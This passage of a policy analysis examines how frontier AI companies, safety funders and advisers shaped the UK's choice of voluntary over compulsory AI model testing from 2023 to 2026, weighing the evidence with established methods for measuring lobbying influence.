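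When Kyle left the department in September, Labour was facing "mounting criticism" for not keeping its promise, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Kyle's last message to business had been about using AI to speed up approvals and cut red tape. The Ada Lovelace Institute was still preparing for a bill that summer. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) summarises the institute's five tests for such a bill, including who would decide what "safe" means and when regulators could intervene.

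City AM reported in *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* that more than 100 MPs and peers backed a campaign by Control AI, a group that wants binding limits on superintelligence. The supporters, who included a former Labour defence secretary and a former Conservative environment minister, urged Starmer to resist American pressure against strict rules. The campaign showed that a law had support in both main parties, but did not produce a bill.

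### The argument over compulsory testing in 2026

In a Lords debate in June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer said the hesitation continued because the United States feared falling behind China, while Britain feared slowing its own growth and pointed to Europe as a warning. The peer noted that people calling for action now included the head of MI5 and the founders of Anthropic, a company that would itself be subject to the law.

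Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended voluntary testing to MPs on 8 July but did not rule out a law. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he told them AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. This was his best argument, but the launch of Mythos 5.1 undermined it less than two months later.

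Burnham had replaced Starmer in July and kept Narayan in the job. At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and electricity to build it, and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this claim to John Buyers, a technology lawyer, who thought the minister was overstating it. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from breaking a criminal ban.

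A larger problem with Narayan's argument is that almost nobody expects a British company to build the dangerous model. Copyright did not stop foreign developers from selling their models in Britain. Breese points to the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. A testing law could apply to models sold in Britain, wherever they were trained.

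In an interview for *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026), Narayan also called for countries to prepare defences against the technology's threats. Such preparation makes sense for a country that does not control the leading developers, and it would be useful with or without a testing law.

OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) presented this as a reversal, though it was close to what Altman had told the Senate in 2023. British ministers could no longer say that the developers regarded compulsory testing as unworkable. OpenAI might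 still prefer one American test to a separate test in every country, as Nick Clegg did in 2024.

In October, despite its public caution, the government tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services such as energy and water. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, Britain could gain the power to compel testing without an AI bill, though ministers would not have to use it.

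On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, set out a fuller programme in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory right of access to models and of any power to restrict or halt a release. The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that companies would hand over a model, disclose an incident, or act when AISI's assessment differed from the companies' own. Three years after Clark's committee had asked for a small bill to support existing regulators, Byrne's called for measures including a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

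### Burnham's policy and Reynolds's objection

Burnham agreed with much of this assessment. On 30 November he told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wanted countries to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks. At home he set up a cabinet committee on AI and asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI.

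He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and planned to speak to Altman. Sunak had met the same three men in May 2023. The official account also mentions AISI's advice, but no outside researcher or nonprofit.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out making pre-release testing a legal duty. He feared that Britain would lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated, Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

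This argument was stronger in 2026 than it would have been in 2023. AISI had found a use for its early access. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it was the only body outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos models early that year. The American government had also shown that it could cut off foreign users altogether. If Washington treated a British testing law as hostile, British hospitals and banks might lose tools that their competitors abroad still had.

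But Britain had also lost access without passing a law. In September, the White House asked for American tests to come first, and neither Britain's restraint nor three years of good relations protected AISI. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The dispute then depends on whether companies would rather submit to a test or give up British customers. OpenAI's threat to leave the much larger European market suggests that companies do bluff about leaving, but no government with a market of Britain's size has made them choose.

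Reynolds was right that no single country can make frontier AI safe by itself. A testing law could have the smaller aim of ensuring that British officials see a model before the British public does. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called in the preceding days for testing before release to become the norm, though that would not necessarily require a law.

### Company lobbying and ministers' own preference

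Ministers' own preference is enough to explain why the government chose voluntary testing over legislation in 2023. The government had chosen light regulation well before Sunak met the three chief executives, and his October speech presented it as a matter of principle. The only bill MPs had formally requested posed little threat to the frontier companies, some of which were publicly recommending stricter rules in Washington than Sunak was willing to consider for the UK.

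This evidence does not rule out that lobbying had an effect. Sunak's growing worry about extreme risks that summer could have changed his mind about legislation, and company executives had many chances to reassure him. His policy stayed the same, which is consistent with successful lobbying but also with an ordinary Conservative dislike of regulation.

The Labour years are a better test of the companies' influence, because ministers started out committed to a law and then retreated, which their party's own preference cannot explain. The reported reasons are American pressure, the wish for growth and the decision to add copyright to the bill. Companies may have encouraged all of these, particularly the American pressure, since they also lobby in Washington. But the best-documented influence on the delay is the US government's, and there is no comparable evidence that a British minister dropped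 the bill at the request of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Companies can also influence a government without asking for anything. TIME noted that Labour had reason not to antagonise the companies' leaders, who could expand or withdraw an industry that ministers were counting on for growth. AISI's Geoffrey Irving said it was hard to avoid keeping laboratories friendly "if you're in a purely voluntary regime". He was explaining how testers behave, but Reynolds applied much the same reasoning to Parliament. Ministers had offered voluntary testing in 2023 as a way to learn enough to legislate well, but by the end of 2026 fear of losing that testing had become one of their main reasons for not legislating.

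## Funders, investments and careers that link companies and advocates

Money and careers can give companies influence over policy without any lobbying. An adviser who has worked for a frontier company, or hopes to, may protect its interests without being asked, and so may a think tank whose donor owns shares in the company. Safety advocates can gain influence over companies and government in the same way. Several people who made British AI policy in 2023 had such ties to companies or advocates, and some had ties to both.

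### Open Philanthropy's grants and its seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, help oversee its safety and governance work, and visit about once a week. He planned to argue for alignment research and close study of future policy problems.

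This was a donation, so it gave Open Philanthropy no share of OpenAI's later profits. Its stated purpose was to influence OpenAI, whereas critics of such links usually suspect that the company gains the influence. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees. The Centre for the Governance of AI later grew out of the institute.

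The OpenAI researchers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei both advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025.

Nobody has shown how much the board seat achieved. One participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it is hard to establish what difference any director made. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

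Open Philanthropy also funded much of the safety movement that the British government later consulted. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research had all received its money before the Taskforce existed. Sharing a funder may help explain why these groups agreed with one another about extreme risks, but it is less helpful in explaining why they agreed with the companies.

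The best-documented British grant came too late to affect the decisions of 2023. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records a grant to the think tank of £4 million over three years, made in August 2024. Open Philanthropy also promised to match up to £3 million that the think tank raised elsewhere, according to *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The think tank had asked for binding standards on foundation models fourteen months before the grant. It had been sending officials evidence on AI since 2022, although it might still have had a future donor in mind when it asked for the standards.

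The Tony Blair Institute had donors from both AI safety and the technology industry. Open Philanthropy gave it $636,000 for work on AI governance. The institute's main funder, according to Dunn, is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle.

Outsiders can no longer easily check for personal ties like those of 2017. In August that year, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most existing disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on people's privacy. The OpenAI disclosure is one of the few that remain, so the lack of similar statements about British nonprofits is not evidence that they had no such ties.

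### Jaan Tallinn's investments and donations

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested in frontier companies and funded people who wanted to restrain them. He was an early investor in DeepMind. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million and included Moskovitz. Two of the safety movement's most important donors therefore stood to gain if Anthropic did well.

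Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He is also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Citizens listed grants to David Krueger, one of the Taskforce's first researchers, including $880,000 from that fund.

Tallinn invested in Anthropic and donated to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of March 2023. He signed the letter even though it applied to Anthropic too, so the donations would have been an odd way to protect his investment. Anthropic's leaders did not sign, although a pause would have hurt the company less than it might appear. Its models were then weaker than GPT-4, and it could have spent the pause catching up.

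### What Ian Hogarth sold

Ian Hogarth had invested in several of the companies whose products the Taskforce would examine or might buy. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four holdings that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the London safety start-up Conjecture, the AI security firm Lakera, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. By February 2025 he had sold the first three and arranged not to profit personally from Stability AI. He had also sold his shares in the AI company Faculty, although officials did not consider them within scope.

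The department set the sale price at what the shares were worth in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards, including his own decisions. Anthropic's value has since risen many times over, so if his holding was large, he gave up a large gain.

DSIT does not give the size of the holdings or the dates of the sales. Hogarth may still have owned Anthropic shares in the summer of 2023, when officials were asking the company for its model weights. The fixed price would have removed most of his financial incentive to treat the company leniently. He remained a partner in his investment fund, Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope.

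### Matt Clifford's investors and family connection

Matt Clifford had links to DeepMind's founders and to a safety nonprofit. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in his company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022, according to The Citizens. How much each of them contributed is unclear. The investments gave Clifford a reason to stay on good terms with them, though they gave him no stake in DeepMind. By the time of the Bletchley summit, Suleyman was running Inflection, one of the nine developers in Sunak's session on the second day.

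A member of Clifford's family was a research scholar at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI and was seconded for a time to the technology department, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. The document does not state when the secondment took place or what it involved.

The same register shows that Clifford had invested in Plural's fund and owned shares in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chaired. Critics of the Taskforce seem to have missed this connection. Clifford was also vice-chair of the institute that Hogarth chaired. These ties left each man badly placed to question the other's conflicts of interest, though there is no sign that either gained from them, and Phasecraft does not build frontier models.

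When Clifford became Keir Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, he agreed not to make new AI investments and to stay out of public procurement decisions. He also had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left the role. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that he had not declared a position with an AI investment fund connected to the advisory firm Hakluyt. The outlet also understood that the department had kept Entrepreneur First's investments out of the register because they were commercially sensitive. The public could therefore see which conflicts officials had chosen to manage, but not all the information behind those choices.

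### Moves between companies, nonprofits and government

| Person | Before government | Main government roles | Other or later roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Centre for the Governance of AI, then OpenAI | Taskforce and AISI from 2023; prime minister's adviser, August 2025 to September 2026 | AISI vice-chair; part-time fellow at the Hoover Institution |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | AISI from early 2024 | — |
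| Henry de Zoete | Start-up founder and investor | No 10 adviser on AI, 2023–24; department adviser, March to August 2026; then AISI director | Oxford fellowships |
| Matt Clifford | Entrepreneur First | Summit representative, 2023; AISI vice-chair; prime minister's adviser, January to July 2025 | Anthropic from September 2026 |
| Rishi Sunak | Finance | Prime minister, October 2022 to July 2024 | Anthropic and Microsoft from 2025 |

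Leung helped to found the Centre for the Governance of AI before she joined OpenAI, so her move to Whitehall could count as a success for the advocates as much as for the company. She is usually described as a former OpenAI executive, as in the headline of Markson (2025), *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*.

Her later jobs might have conflicted with each other. According to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she divided her time between AISI and No 10, where she was to help Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects. A prime minister who wants investment from OpenAI may not welcome bad news about its models. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

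Irving did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI. Few people without similar experience could have done his job, because in 2023 most of the world's experience with the largest models was inside a handful of companies. A rule against hiring from them would have left the government with testers who knew much less than the people whose models they were testing.

De Zoete's connection to OpenAI is probably weaker than Dunn's description suggests. Dunn writes that de Zoete had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley. De Zoete's official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, mentions investment from Y Combinator, the start-up funder that Altman ran at the time. De Zoete went through its programme in 2018 with a company that switched people's energy suppliers, so Altman was presumably his investor rather than his colleague. The connection may still have made it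 easier for de Zoete to bring OpenAI into Downing Street.

After leaving No 10, he went to Oxford rather than a frontier company. He returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the department would not say whether it had advertised the post or considered anyone else. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he became director of AISI five months later. He had worked to attract technology investors, and now ran the body that tests some technology companies' most important products.

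### Rishi Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft

In 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. He arranged to give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

Former ministers had to seek advice on new jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). In ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), its advice on the Anthropic post, the committee set these conditions:

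- Sunak must not use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the British government for Anthropic or start any contact with it on the company's behalf.
- During the same period, he must not advise on bids or contracts involving the government.
- His advice must also be limited to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and must not conflict with his work as prime minister.

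The conditions for Microsoft were essentially the same. Sunak left office in July 2024, so the two-year restrictions ended in July 2026, about nine months after the government published the advice. A separate rule bans serving MPs from paid lobbying.

ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the Anthropic job as a reward. Sunak had made no decision specific to the company and had met it only once, at the roundtable of 24 May 2023. Anthropic approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. But the committee accepted that some of his policies might have benefited the company, and that people could reasonably worry about a former prime minister giving Anthropic unfair influence.

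ACOBA's second letter, the *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft post, casts some doubt on the claim of a single meeting. According to a Cabinet Office list in the letter, Sunak met OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April 2023 to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. His published return for that day names only DeepMind. The list is probably wrong, since it conflicts with both the return and the Anthropic letter. If it is right, Sunak met all three companies on the day ministers announced the Taskforce's funding, and the companies had even less reason to be surprised when he raised the risks a month later.

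### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's move caused more trouble because he tried to keep a public job. His appointment to run Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America became public on 2 September 2026. He planned to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. ARIA also had a commercial licence with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

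Officials had known about Clifford's new job since 31 July and had approved the arrangement in August, provided he stayed out of decisions that might benefit his new employer. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Two days after her letter, Clifford decided to resign. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told her that Clifford would stay until 6 November and that ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic before then.

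Critics also objected to Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) called him Britain's best-connected AI lobbyist and complained that British start-ups would now have to compete against a man who was supposed to champion them. The Next Web noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

A job taken in 2025 or 2026 could have affected decisions in 2023 only if the person expected a job like it. There is no evidence that Sunak or Clifford did. A general expectation that AI companies might hire them later is harder to rule out, since anyone working on AI policy could see that the companies were rich and hired former officials. Hiring Clifford did not make Anthropic more cooperative in the short run. A week after his job became public, Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused to submit its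 latest model to AISI, though the White House may have played a part in the refusal.

### The jointly written paper on frontier regulation

The clearest example of companies and advocates working together is the July 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its 24 authors included Jess Whittlestone, Leung, who was still at OpenAI, and others from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Authorship did not commit anyone's employer to the paper's claims, and not every author necessarily agreed with all of them.

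"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It described them as hard to regulate because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, developers struggled to prevent misuse after release, and models could spread quickly through theft or open publication.

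The paper proposed safety standards that experts would develop and update. Developers would assess a model's risks thoroughly before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it for problems afterwards. Developers would also have to register with regulators and report to them. To enforce the standards, a government could empower a supervisory body to punish violations, or require licences to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them. The paper described self-regulation as a useful first step but argued that government intervention would be necessary.

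That month Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who favours open models, objected that such rules would concentrate power in the few companies able to satisfy them. This is a serious objection to licensing, and it suggests a possible motive for OpenAI and Google DeepMind to support the paper. The focus on future frontier models also left out most of the products the two companies were already selling.

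But the nonprofit authors do not seem to have weakened their demands to suit their company colleagues. Whittlestone's own June plan, which called for voluntary reports, was milder than the joint paper, and at Bletchley in November her think tank was still calling for mandatory tests. Altman had also backed licensing before the paper came out, so the two groups may simply have agreed.

The paper used "frontier AI" in its title about three weeks before the companies launched their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This makes it less likely that the companies supplied the term to the government through the Forum. Ministers adopted the term and the paper's interest in outside testing, but not the compulsory reporting, enforcement powers or licences it discussed.

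### Whether the links steered anyone

There are good reasons to suspect the links favoured the companies. People who have shared employers, funders and even a house are likely to trust one another. An official who is friends with a company's safety staff may find a voluntary agreement more reassuring than an official who doesn't know them. Someone who might want a job at a frontier company also has a reason not to embarrass it. Such influence would be hard to detect because it requires no bribe or instruction.

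The same friendships could help advocates persuade companies. Open Philanthropy paid for a seat on OpenAI's board for this purpose, and Anthropic based its safety policy on a framework that Christiano's colleagues had developed. At AISI, Leung could pursue inside government some of the testing she had proposed at OpenAI.

The most useful evidence comes from cases in which a linked person had to choose, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman on 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Helen Toner, a director who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, voted to remove him, so her background clearly did not make her loyal to the company's management. But advocates could get onto a company's board and still lose when its commercial interests were at stake. Altman was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Toner lost her seat.

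British officials asked for the companies' model weights while Hogarth, a former Anthropic investor, chaired the Taskforce. In August 2026, while Leung and Irving held senior posts at AISI, the institute published its report on attacks on real people by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The report is weaker evidence of officials' independence from the companies than it looks, because both had worked for Anthropic's competitors. There is no documented case of an AISI official protecting a former employer, but a quiet decision to drop a test or soften a finding would leave little trace.

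The links may have had the most effect on whom the government regarded as an expert. The companies and the safety nonprofits could each recommend people whom the other already knew and respected. Unions and rights groups had few such connections, and none of their staff moved into the senior posts in the table.

METR, the testing group that grew out of Christiano's nonprofit, shows how valuable a company's trust can be. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR internal data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The result was not reassuring, and Anthropic broadly agreed with it, but the company also had parts of the report removed. When Liam Byrne's committee asked about the missing passages, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial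 Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on the company's behalf that they were too commercially sensitive to share, even with MPs. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

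## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Personal ties can explain how a company or an advocate might have influenced a decision, but finding out whether they did requires other evidence. Political scientists who study lobbying use three main methods: comparing what a group wanted with what it got, tracing the steps that led to a decision, and asking people which groups had influence. Andreas Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviewed all three and found that each is prone to predictable errors.

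Influence is hard to measure partly because a group can gain it in several ways. According to Dür, it can lobby decision-makers directly, campaign to change public opinion, help determine who makes the decisions, or be so important to the economy that ministers avoid upsetting it without being asked. Britain has possible examples of all four: the Downing Street briefings, the open letters, the Californian researchers who recruited for the Taskforce, and Labour's reluctance to antagonise companies that might invest.

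### Comparing requests with outcomes

The simplest way to assess influence is to measure how close a decision came to what each group wanted, which researchers call preference attainment. Its main advantage is that it can detect influence that left no record, because even secret lobbying should affect the decision if it works. The table applies this method to the six cases. The last column separately rates the evidence about who caused the outcome, since a group may like an outcome it did not cause.

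| Case | What frontier companies wanted | What safety advocates wanted | What happened | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing Street briefings and meeting, to May 2023 | Governments to take extreme risks seriously | The same, with regulation or a pause to follow | Sunak reportedly pressed the three chief executives about the risks | Moderate for company briefings and for Hinton; weak for nonprofits |
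| Promise of access to models, June 2023 | To offer access but keep the model weights | Outside testing, plus reports on training and test results | "Early or priority access", with no weights and no reports | Strong that companies kept the weights; weak on whose idea the promise was |
| Taskforce, April to November 2023 | No known request about its design; they welcomed AISI | Public testing and research on extreme risks | Safety became the main purpose, without legal powers | Moderate that advocates influenced the research; weak on what changed the purpose |
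| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | No known request about the agenda from the three; Meta reportedly disliked the focus on safety | Attention to extreme risks; scaling policies, with regulation later | An agenda on frontier AI; voluntary guidance on scaling | Strong for ARC Evals on scaling; weak on the agenda |
| Testing agreement, November 2023 | Clear, limited tests and few duplicate demands from governments | Independent tests before release, which some wanted to be compulsory | A shared aim, then uneven access | Strong that access depended on the companies, and later on Washington; weak on who influenced the text |
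| Voluntary testing instead of a law, from 2023 | Divided: some publicly backed licensing or compulsory tests, others resisted new rules | Mostly compulsory tests and reporting | No AI law | Strong for ministers' own preference in 2023; moderate for American pressure later; weak for company lobbying |

The weak ratings are mostly for decisions on which the companies and advocates agreed, or on which the companies made no known request. Sunak could have become worried about extreme risks by listening to Altman, Hinton or both, so his worry does not show who persuaded him. AISI's creation is similarly hard to attribute, because advocates wanted a public body to test models and the companies were happy to have one.

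Dür expects this method to overestimate influence, because a group can get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its lobbying, such as ministers already agreeing with it.

### What the disagreements add

The dispute over model weights is the clearest case of companies getting their way, because the government asked for the weights, the companies refused, and officials gave up. But no advocate is known to have asked for the weights, and many had security reasons not to. The dispute therefore shows that the companies could resist the government, but not that they had more influence over it than the advocates did.

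The reporting scheme proposed by Mulani and Whittlestone is a better comparison, because advocates asked for it and the June promise did not include it. The companies helped word the promise, so they had a chance to exclude reporting, but there is no record that anyone proposed it during the talks.

It is harder to tell who won on compulsory testing. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several advocates all recommended some form of it in 2023, but British ministers declined to require it. If the companies meant what they said, both groups lost, but if they privately hoped to avoid the law they were recommending, the companies won.

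Preference attainment can't show what the companies really wanted because, as Dür points out, researchers usually observe a group's stated position, which may be strategic. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, leaned towards the less flattering interpretation that the companies were, overall, trying to avoid strict American and British rules. OpenAI's lobbying for lighter duties in the EU fits that interpretation, although a company can consistently want tests for its most powerful models and fewer obligations for the rest.

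The companies disagreed about licensing, and Britain did not introduce it. This went against the companies that stood to gain most from it, though they seem to have asked for it less insistently in Britain than in Washington.

How successful each side looks also depends on the starting point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), a study of EU lobbying, found that assessments of success change when researchers account for the reversion point, which is what would happen without a new agreement. In Britain in early 2023, the reversion point was light regulation with no compulsory testing, no reports and no pause. The companies' clearest successes, including keeping their model weights, left that situation unchanged, while the advocates' clearest successes added guidance on scaling policies, an international scientific report under Bengio, and a public body that studied the dangers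 they had been describing.

The final result was closer to what the companies wanted, since many advocates also wanted binding rules and did not get them. But the advocates did at least as well if success is measured by how far policy moved. I would put more weight on movement, because keeping policy as it is often takes no influence.

Dür notes that a group that loses on four issues out of five may still be very influential if the fifth is the one it cares about. The frontier companies probably cared most about keeping control of their weights and release dates, and they kept both. Dür also describes a more formal version of the method, in which a researcher compares every pair of groups and scores whose position was closer to the decision. For nine organisations, that means 36 comparisons on each issue. This scoring penalises groups with extreme positions. The Future of Life Institute would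 score badly because the pause it called for never happened, even if its letter made ministers more willing to set up a testing body.

### Tracing the steps of a decision

In process tracing, a researcher tries to document each link between a group's efforts and the final decision: what the group wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded, and whether the group was satisfied afterwards. Dür cites a study that credited a club of European industrialists with helping to revive European integration in the 1980s. The club had access to leaders, its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and the timing matched.

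Of the British cases, responsible scaling has the most complete chain of this kind, from ARC Evals through Anthropic to the government's guidance. The main missing link is how Donelan or her officials first heard of the idea. Most of the chain for the Taskforce's change of purpose is missing.

Process tracing tends to underestimate influence because researchers are tempted to treat gaps in the records as evidence that nothing happened. In Britain, these gaps probably distort the picture of each group differently. Official lists record the companies' meetings with ministers but not a researcher's conversations with an adviser. The advocates published detailed proposals, while the companies made many of their requests in private. The surviving records may therefore exaggerate the companies' advantage in access and the advocates' advantage in ideas.

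Counting meetings is a poor substitute for the missing links. A group may lobby very little because ministers already agree with it or have anticipated its objections. Dür gives the example of EU farm policy, where officials probably consider how farmers will react before they propose anything. Jonathan Reynolds did something similar in 2026 when he ruled out a testing law, partly because he feared losing access to models.

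Later events weaken the explanation that Google DeepMind cooperated in early 2024 because it was close to the British government. The company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving AISI pre-release access, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. That August, 60 parliamentarians signed a letter of complaint organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. DeepMind was still based in London, so location cannot be the whole explanation. Ministers had by then delayed their AI bill again, which may have reduced the pressure to cooperate, though one launch is limited evidence.

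Six cases are also too few to support a general rule, especially since they are well known partly because they were prominent. Dür describes a much larger American project, covering 98 issues, which found that a group's money was a weak predictor of success and that businesses did only slightly better than other groups. The project predates the AI boom, but it is a reason not to assume that the companies won simply because they were rich.

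### Asking people who mattered

The third method is to ask participants or well-informed observers who had influence, usually in a survey. Political scientists call the result attributed influence. People who were there may know about private conversations and friendships that no document records, but their answers measure their beliefs about influence, which can be wrong. For British AI policy, the closest equivalent to such a survey is what participants have told journalists and MPs.

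Sunak gave the companies some of the credit. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered a week before the summit, he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of these risks. This is direct testimony from the person who made the decisions, but it also helped him defend an unusual summit by showing that the people building the technology shared his concern.

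Most insiders have reasons to misrepresent who had influence. According to Dür, lobby groups may exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down to keep opponents from organising against them. Decision-makers tend to deny that anyone influenced them. In EU trade policy, campaigners complained that business had all the power, while business lobbyists complained about the campaigners.

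The British cases offer similar temptations:

- Safety nonprofits need to show donors that they achieve something, but claiming too much would support the accusation that a small network had captured the Taskforce.
- Companies like to be known for cooperating with government testers, but not for designing the tests.
- Former ministers and advisers look better if they challenged the companies than if they took their advice.

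The officials who told TIME that asking for the weights had been a mistake are more believable because they were admitting to a poor decision. TIME called the episode an early lesson in "where the real power lay". Its story of Sunak surprising the chief executives is less certain because it flatters him.

Later interviews have the additional problem that the speaker may by then be working for an AI company. Sunak was advising Anthropic and Microsoft when he told a Bloomberg columnist in November 2025 that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" and praised the companies for working well with the London testers, according to *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025). He had also opposed early legislation in 2023, so the jobs may not explain his view, but the interview adds little to the evidence about what he thought at the time.

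Some of the best testimony about company influence concerns Labour. Demis Hassabis spoke to Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024 and presented AI as a solution to the government's problems. Simon Case, then the cabinet secretary, attended the meeting and told Dunn on the record that the presentations made ministers think "this is the thing that could deliver". However, Hassabis was discussing growth and public services, and ministers had left the AI bill out of the King's Speech four months earlier. His presentation might help explain why they did not bring the bill back, but not why they first left it out.

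Observers can also repeat one another's mistakes. The Star's account of AISI's origin overlooks the Taskforce's earlier funding. If other writers adopt that account, their articles may look like independent confirmation of it.

Dür recommends combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. All three methods give the same answer for the weights, where the companies got the result they wanted, the steps are known, and officials admitted that they had backed down. The methods give different answers for the summit's agenda. The result suited the safety advocates and probably the frontier companies, and critics blamed the companies, but nobody has documented a request from either group that changed the agenda.

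### Whether this was regulatory capture

Critics of the summit and the Taskforce often complained of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous, arguing that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). *Law Proofing the Future* describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions applied in Britain in 2023.

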